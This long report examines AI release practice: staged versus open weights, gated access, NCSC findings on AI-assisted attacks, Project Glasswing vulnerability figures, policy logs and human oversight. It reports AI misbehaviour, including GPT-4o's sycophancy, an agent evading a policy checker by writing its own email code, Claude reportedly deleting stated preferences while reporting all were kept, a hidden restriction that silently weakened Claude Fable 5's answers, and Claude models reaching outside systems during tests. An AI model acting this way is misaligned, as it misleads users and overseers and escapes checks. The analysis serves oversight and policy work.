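Staged openness keeps some of the benefit of gates. A developer can host a model for several months, study how people use it, and publish the weights only if the evidence is good. It can also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But the hosted model runs with its safeguards on, so a clean record is weak evidence of what people will do after removing them. The developer should therefore also fine-tune the model to misbehave and test the result. Toh and Jain consider this the test that matters for any release of weights. The standard for the last gate should be higher than for the others because published weights cannot be recalled.

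Developers can also offer a gated download, checking each applicant's identity and purpose before sending the weights. Solaiman calls this technically unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues, but thinks it still creates a useful barrier. Meta restricted who could use its first LLaMA model, but in March 2023 the weights became available to practically anyone.

A gated download gets less secure with every person admitted, since one leak is enough. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

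1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 100 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. A gated download can therefore work for a small group of auditors, but for a large research community it mostly just delays a leak.

Hosts and deployers can also add their own controls. Companies that specialise in hosting models know which models their customers are using, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Monitoring is harder on a cloud service that only rents out computers, and hardest on a user's own machine.

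Basdevant and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system more than of the model. When a model is asked to write a message from a bank's fraud department, the request doesn't show whether the bank or a thief sent it, but the company that built the product may know. Deployers can add content filters and logs to an open model. A hospital that runs one on its own servers could introduce it ward by ward, record every policy decision and switch it off at night, without asking the developer. The hospital may also get a better log than it would from a hosted service, because it controls every component.

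A careful deployer therefore loses little protection against accidents by using public weights, though it has to install corrections itself. These controls do almost nothing against deliberate misuse, because a fraudster will not install a filter against fraud. The developer and deployer may also each assume that the other has dealt with safety. Kapoor and colleagues want developers of open models to state which safeguards they have built and which they are leaving to others.

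### The reply from supporters of restricted access

Few people who favour restrictions want to restrict every model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recommended against unrestricted release only for the most capable models, and proposed staged release and gated access to keep many of the benefits of openness. Toh and Jain also accept those benefits. They would publish the weights of modest models meant for learning, require registration for many of the stronger ones used in research and business, and offer frontier models only to vetted organisations, through hosted or similarly controlled access that is logged and can be revoked.

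The scheme assigns a model to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of application, intended use and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest one applies. A system that can acquire resources or create sub-agents may therefore belong in the top tier even if its test scores are moderate. This rule is sensible for hosted systems but hard to apply to downloadable models, because autonomy comes partly from the software around a model. Someone could download a middle-tier model and turn it into a top-tier agent that nobody has classified.

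Recent evidence for restriction comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that direct AI agents to probe a target. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a security firm that found such programs running on 8,105 machines. States benefit as well, since Russian hackers retrain open models instead of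 building their own from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

Supporters of open release can cite the same report in reply. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Illegal resellers offer access to hosted models, so keeping weights private would not have denied these attackers access. The attack programs began as tools for testing defences, and in an earlier assessment the NCSC expected capable open models to make both defensive and offensive tools easier to build. Restricting future models would also leave criminals with the present ones.

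That answer addresses prevention better than marginal risk, because cheaper attacks can do more harm even if they are no more sophisticated. Suppose a gang spends $10,000 a month and one target in 500 has left a password exposed. At $100 a target, the gang can try 100 targets and will usually break into none. At $1 a target with an open model, it can try 10,000 and break into about 20. If resold access to a closed model would have cost $2 a target, the gang could still have broken into about 10. On these invented figures, the open model accounts for half of the break-ins. Calculating the real share would require knowing what attackers would have used instead and what it would have cost.

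Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for automated flaw-finding also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between the two sides would not shift sharply as models improved. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, now expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature. Current attacks are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future programs may be stealthier. Relying on the 2024 rating now would require redoing the analysis with today's models and attackers.

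## Does staged release catch problems early?

Supporters of staged release expect three benefits from it, whether the developer eventually publishes the model's weights or keeps them private. Early stages should reveal faults, small stages should limit the damage from faults that get through, and a restricted period should give defenders time to prepare. A release can provide one of these benefits without another. For example, if a fault harms 1% of users for a month and nobody notices, the small stage limited the damage but did not reveal the fault.

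### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

During the nine months of the GPT-2 release, researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories that the model had written as continuations of a real New York Times article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which was close to the figure for real articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick stories, found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This is useful evidence for a release decision because it suggests that the last release added less risk than the one before it.

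Work on detecting machine-written text gave a less reassuring result. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simple detector was correct 88% of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest version. However, detectors trained on the smaller versions' text did worse on the larger versions' text, so a defence built only during the early stages would have been poorly suited to the last one.

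Most of these findings came from researchers with private access to the larger versions, so OpenAI could have run the same studies without a public release. The public stages mainly tested whether people would misuse the model, and OpenAI's staff saw almost no sign of misuse in the forums they watched. The delay gave OpenAI time for research, but the early releases revealed few faults.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

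In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-launch checks.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
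| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Personal judgement of how the model behaved | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed | None |

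The trial with a small number of users was an early stage, and its results were misleading. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it judged the trial by the same kind of rating. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that would score well in the trial. A larger trial would have given a more precise measure of how much users enjoyed being flattered, but would not have shown that the flattery was a problem.

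OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A release gate therefore has to test the finished version, even if each change did well on its own.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could block a launch.

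OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus learned from three days of real use what its checks had missed, but by then the update had reached everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Holding the update at 5% for a week would have exposed about 25 million of them. It might also have delayed the discovery, since OpenAI would have received only about a twentieth as many complaints.

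### Two outages that reached everyone at once

Ordinary software offers clearer evidence on whether staging limits damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. A new detection rule in the file needed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory past the end of the input list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool was also designed for 21 inputs, so it passed the file.

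CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand because they could not start and so could not download a correction. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program, but configuration files like this one went to everyone at once. If 1% of those computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed almost immediately, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release there. It has since begun to release such files in stages.

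Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows that staged release can miss a fault. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control, which checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within its quota. It introduced the code one region at a time. But the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the rollout, so no region showed a problem.

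Then someone installed a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, which disrupted Google's own products and outside services such as Spotify and Discord. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty part everywhere within about 40. One large region still took nearly three hours to recover, because many copies of the program restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on. Google concluded that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault before it reached customers.

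Both companies used some form of staged release for their programs but sent the data that controlled those programs to everyone at once. The online shop made the same mistake with its refund policy.

The outages are only partly comparable to AI failures. A crash is obvious within seconds, but OpenAI needed days to recognise the flattery. A small stage limits the damage only if someone notices the fault before the next stage opens. A hosted model is easier to restore than millions of crashed computers, but OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already followed. The outages were also accidents, so they provide little evidence about misuse. They are not a random sample either, since a canary release that catches a fault rarely makes the news.

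### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The update does not give the total number of flaws the partners fixed, and unfixed flaws remain open to attack.

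Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated. The totals cover flaws of every severity that any Claude model found.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
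| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and may reasonably leave some minor ones unpatched. However, users remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

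Checking also takes a long time. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but the ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

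The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It does publish a hash of each finding so outsiders can later confirm that nobody rewrote it, but this does not explain why the totals disagree.

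It is also unclear how much the restricted model contributed to the result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI found a much clearer advance in writing exploits, estimating that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. That makes early repairs more valuable, because attackers use exploits to break in through known flaws.

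### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On some measures, it took less time. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But OpenAI reserved its strongest security functions for vetted users, so GPT-5.6 alone did not end the defenders' head start.

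The time gained by staged release would end once an open model with the same abilities came out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the best open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat the recent jump to Mythos Preview on the same schedule. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a security evaluation, while leading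 US models averaged 76.2%.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety because it considered the model very good at exploiting flaws (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). In Anthropic's later test on ExploitBench, the model produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), so by this measure the head start lasted less than five months.

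A broader measure suggests a longer gap between open and closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined many benchmarks and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 realistic attack scenarios, a record for an open model, and refused none. But Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that in a separate test of finding flaws, remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Tests on public code may therefore overstate newer models' abilities. Most likely, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up at writing browser exploits but not at security work in general.

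Five to seven months was plenty for an organisation like Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release, but far too short for volunteer-run projects. When Z.ai was about to publish GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Z.ai's two-week delay was barely long enough to be useful, since serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

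### Testers, commercial pressure and the defenders left out

Critics of staged release point out that early users may differ from later ones in the ways that matter most. A trial limited to trusted users, such as Glasswing's partners, leaves out the likely attackers. The GPT-4o trial used ordinary users, but an average rating can hide problems among the people at greatest risk. If one user in 10,000 is in a mental health crisis, a trial of 50,000 people includes about five of them, too few to noticeably change the overall rating.

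OpenAI responded by planning an extra "alpha" stage for volunteers. Volunteers will probably be more enthusiastic and more experienced than the average user, which could make this problem worse. But they may also describe faults that a thumbs-up button can't capture. It seems better to use a random sample to find common faults and to have experts test separately for rare, serious ones.

A second worry is that the people who decide whether to release a model usually have a commercial reason to approve it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI chose favourable numbers over the unease of a few experts. Its account doesn't show that money decided the matter, but a model that users like is also good for business, so a company has little incentive to distrust evidence that users like it. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Its delay of GPT-6 Astra shows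 that a developer can hold back a flagship model, but the warning in that case was a break-in at another company, which is much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is slightly off.

The third objection is that restrictions also keep out defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that attackers could now run a near-frontier open model unobserved while most defenders had no access to the best closed one. Anthropic concedes part of this. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, but by June it had invited only about 200.

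Anthropic replies that it picked organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Weaker public models also help. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, which they can change without waiting for a volunteer. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that any qualified security team can apply for. Saxe's objection still applies to an organisation such as a regional hospital that runs custom software. No Glasswing partner will repair that software, and the hospital may not have a security team to apply for access.

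### The release that nobody can observe

A developer releases each model only once, so no one can compare a staged release with an immediate full release of the same model. If few attacks follow a staged release, the restrictions may have prevented them, or the model may never have been as dangerous as its developer feared. The low level of GPT-2 misuse fits both explanations.

Comparing different models does not settle the question, because developers are most cautious with the models that worry them most. A hospital's intensive care unit has more deaths than its other wards because its patients are sicker. Similarly, a restricted model could be followed by more attacks than an unrestricted one even if restricting it was the right decision. Some sceptics observed that GPT-5.5 seemed as capable as Mythos Preview and caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI found that the two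 models seemed equally capable partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version the Glasswing partners received was much better at writing exploits.

A canary release to randomly chosen users provides a valid comparison only when each user's outcome depends solely on the version that user receives. Security outcomes don't meet this condition. A patch written by one Glasswing partner also protects customers outside the project, and an attacker with early access can harm people who never use the model, so there is no unaffected group to compare with.

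Researchers can still look for partial evidence, such as how often other people find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If such overlaps are common rather than rare, attackers could probably have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview, and restricting it gave defenders less time than the dates suggest.

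## Can policy logs be trusted, and does anyone check them?

Garrity could dispute Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing because the company had published a ledger of its findings. Most policy logs stay inside the company that keeps them, so a customer or regulator who relies on one also relies on the company. The log may omit actions or contain false entries, and even a complete and accurate log may go unread for months.

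### Actions that never reach the checkpoint

A policy checker can log only what passes through it. Kaptein and colleagues consider an agent that has an approved email tool, which the checker monitors, but can also write and run code. The agent can write a short program that sends email directly, and the log will have no entry for it. They called this an emerging problem in March 2026, because most agents that companies used could not run code freely, though coding agents can.

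People probably cause more gaps than agents do. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to concern the same gap. Over eleven months, 133 million chats average about 400,000 a day. Comparing the number of chats with the number of classifier decisions each night would have exposed such a shortfall at once, provided someone had listed contractors' chats among those the classifier should cover.

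One remedy is to design the system so that unchecked actions fail. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, an action goes ahead only if every control involved confirms that it has done its part. For email, the mail server could reject any message without the checker's approval, and the network could block other mail services. The agent's homemade program would still run, but its emails would not be delivered.

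This works well if the company controls every route the agent could use to reach outside systems. The paper argues for its guarantees from the structure of the design and gives no formal proof. Even with a proof, the guarantees would fail if the agent could reach a forgotten test server with its own internet connection. Companies should therefore also compare the log with a record the agent can't influence, such as the bank's list of payments.

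### What a signature leaves open

Suppose the log entry for the €6,000 invoice is validly signed and lists version 7 of the payments policy as the one the checker applied. As Beshane points out, a program could have written and signed that entry without evaluating the policy. The earlier version of RuntimeGuard-AI included a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Beshane removed the proof because it had nothing to do with the policy, though a customer who saw it in a list of features might well have found it reassuring.

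The rebuilt prototype takes the model's name, the user's name and the time from the application that calls it. If the application still labels its requests "April release" in June, the log will record that label. Someone with full control of the machine can also drop records before the system seals them into a Merkle tree, show two customers different versions of the log, or restore an older copy of everything.

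Outside witnesses can expose some of this tampering if customers compare the latest hash they received with the one the witness holds. To show that the policy ran, a company could use trusted execution, in which the hardware provides evidence of which program is running, or a proof that covers the policy itself, though both add complexity. For a simple spending limit, rerunning a sample of decisions provides much of the same assurance, but the auditor should take the amounts from bank records, not the log. If the log understates an invoice as €600, a rerun using that figure will wrongly show that it needed no approval.

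### The model's own account

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. This text resembles a log, but the model may leave out what led to an action or describe a plan it did not follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The reason given for each decision in a policy log should therefore come from the policy checker, which can record the rule it applied.

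A dispute in November 2026 shows how much an agent's reports can differ from its actions. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of sabotaging the company's software. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) recounts a timeline that Keeper's engineer assembled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and code history.

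On 20 October a manager told Claude to keep every preference members had stated about looks, unless doing so made matching less accurate. Claude agreed, but within two hours its helper agents had set aside ethnicity and skin tone. Two days later Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. One of its review agents then said a person should decide, but another agent deleted those preferences anyway. In November Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted had lost all of those preferences.

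The charge of sabotage is doubtful, because Kozloski had asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to look for sabotage specifically. Neon also summarised the timeline. In Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus denies that the company trained Claude to sabotage work, but says that Claude can stick too closely to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. If the timeline is accurate, though, a manager who read only Claude's messages would have thought all was well. The review agent had in effect reached the policy decision "ask a person", but nothing made the change wait for an answer.

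Questioning the model afterwards is a poor substitute for a log. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, told critics of Claude that chatbots almost always apologise when challenged, even when they made the right choice.

### Safeguards that users could not see

An accurate log is little use to users who don't know that a rule was applied. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model silently weakened some answers about developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the card's examples, which included designing specialised chips and building the systems that train large models.

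Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, Anthropic argued that enforcing this ban through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share would have been far higher for people who train language models for a living.

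The criticism came from people who usually disagree with one another. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for research that it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about medical researchers whose work involves AI. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert found the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He thought the hidden filter caused the harm.

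Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it had made the wrong trade-off. In the explanation Willison reproduces, it said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users probing it. It said a hidden one could be narrower, raise very few false alarms and be ready for the launch. Anthropic decided to switch to the visible fallback it used for other restricted topics and to have its API return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

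Secrecy can make a restriction harder to evade, because an attacker who sees every refusal can keep rewording the request until one version works. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests. But a hidden restriction can corrupt honest work. A researcher comparing two training methods might reject the better one because Claude had deliberately given poor help with it.

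The episode also made later denials harder to believe. During the November complaints, Arbus said that Anthropic was not weakening answers about AI research at serving time, and that it had done so only in Fable 5's first two days. He acknowledged that Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research is limited, apparently through training. A limit trained into the model does not apply a rule to each request, so a policy log has nothing to record. Users can learn of it only if the developer discloses it or someone finds it by testing.

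### Who should see a policy decision

ISACA expects auditors, lawyers, regulators, security chiefs and boards all to eventually ask for the sequence of controls behind an answer. Their needs probably differ more than this suggests.

A user needs to know that a rule changed the answer, roughly which rule it was, and where to complain. The classifier's exact score would add little for most people, and an attacker could use it to see how close each attempt had come to getting past the classifier.

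A deployer needs enough detail to tell its own faults from the developer's. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on Fable 5 and a customer complains that the answers have become worse. If the API returns a reason for each refusal, the company can check within minutes whether a refusal was involved. Without those reasons, its engineers might search their own code for a week. But the deployer decides what its product displays, so the customer may never see Anthropic's notice unless a contract requires the deployer to pass it on.

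Auditors need individual records and the data behind them, and they should choose which records to examine, since a company could leave out those that reflect badly on it. A regulator can usually work with totals, such as the number of requests a safeguard blocked each month, and demand particular records after a serious incident. Giving regulators permanent access to every record would worry many customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers in June that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become closely related.

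### Keeping records and deleting data

Records that help an investigator reconstruct a conversation would also help a hacker or an opposing lawyer. Some businesses therefore have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and answers after responding. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 that overrode such contracts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. CMOtech UK reports that the rule also covered customers who used the models through other companies' services.

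Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything but safety. It wanted to use the records to detect attacks and to reduce false alarms. Keeping them also helps customers, because a company can't study a wrongly blocked request after deleting it.

Customers objected anyway, and in September Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says give customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it can still police malicious use. If it can do both, better engineering has removed part of the conflict between privacy and policing misuse. Disputes are harder to settle, though, because an outside investigator can't examine data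 that nobody kept.

A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright lawsuits brought by the New York Times and others. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. It did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored no such logs for them. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

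A log can reduce the conflict by storing less. Beshane's prototype stores hashes of the request and selected details, but not the prompt. A customer who kept a copy of the prompt can later prove that it matches. But hashing does not hide a field with few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, and a laptop can hash them all almost instantly to find the match. Adding a long secret random number before hashing prevents this, and destroying the number later stops anyone from testing guesses against the hash.

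Investigators can do less with a log that holds only hashes. The online shop found its 240 wrong refunds by rerunning 360 requests, which it could not have done from hashes alone. For payments, it seems better to keep the few facts the rule uses, such as the amount and the number of days late, and delete the conversation. A safety classifier's decisions depend on the conversation itself, so they are much harder to review once it has been deleted.

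### Who reads the logs

Few tools help people find problems in policy logs. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners about the tools they use to audit AI systems. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a summary of the research, covers more than 400 tools and finds that most concentrate on evaluation. They give much less help with discovering harms, communicating audit results or supporting advocacy. People reading policy logs most need help with discovery, because they often don't know what kind of harm to look for. Software that stores millions of decisions may not show which ones are worth reading.

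Anthropic missed an incident when it searched its own transcripts. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts, from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic discovered that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

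Evidence of the January incident had therefore existed for about seven months, and it was found because an outsider was about to receive some files. If Anthropic had applied its 30-day rule for customer traffic to these internal tests, the transcripts might have been deleted by March.

Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, the same review would take a person about 74 working years. Random checks would almost certainly miss events this rare. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 from the full set would have about a one in 12,000 chance of including any of them.

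Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and it may be closely related to the model under review. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. Claude took 24 minutes and began its response by disclosing its conflict of interest. The conflict remains even when disclosed, and Keeper's audit shows that a rival's model isn't obviously neutral either.

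In both cases, the records were more useful for diagnosing a problem than for noticing it. Keeper published its timeline within hours of the accusation, but by then the rule had been in its code for about five weeks. A company could run a drill to measure how much a policy log helps with diagnosis. It would plant the same fault in two copies of a system, give one team the policy log and the other only transcripts, and time how long each took to identify the cause.

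Outside reviewers with access to internal material can find evidence that a public report leaves out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected the company to update the public version. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

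This was still a limited check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, which is Anthropic's account of its monitoring, and not from the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It saw extensive internal data and agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. This let readers judge how far to trust conclusions based on evidence they couldn't see.

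## Can people intervene in time and judge well?

Unlike METR's reviewers, who could study Anthropic's evidence at length before reaching a conclusion, a person who has to approve an agent's next step may have a few seconds and one line of text. Approvals and emergency overrides both depend on someone noticing a problem and on a control that then works before the damage spreads.

### Oversight rules and who takes the blame

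*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on how people should oversee algorithms that help governments decide matters such as bail and welfare benefits. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others instruct officials to use their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

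Green argues that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, typically to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's results did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong results more.

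Green also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't catch errors makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, partly because judges could disagree with it. Green argues that if the court doubted the scores, it should have kept them out of sentencing until they improved. Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

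This is a better reason not to assume that oversight works than to go without it. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors.

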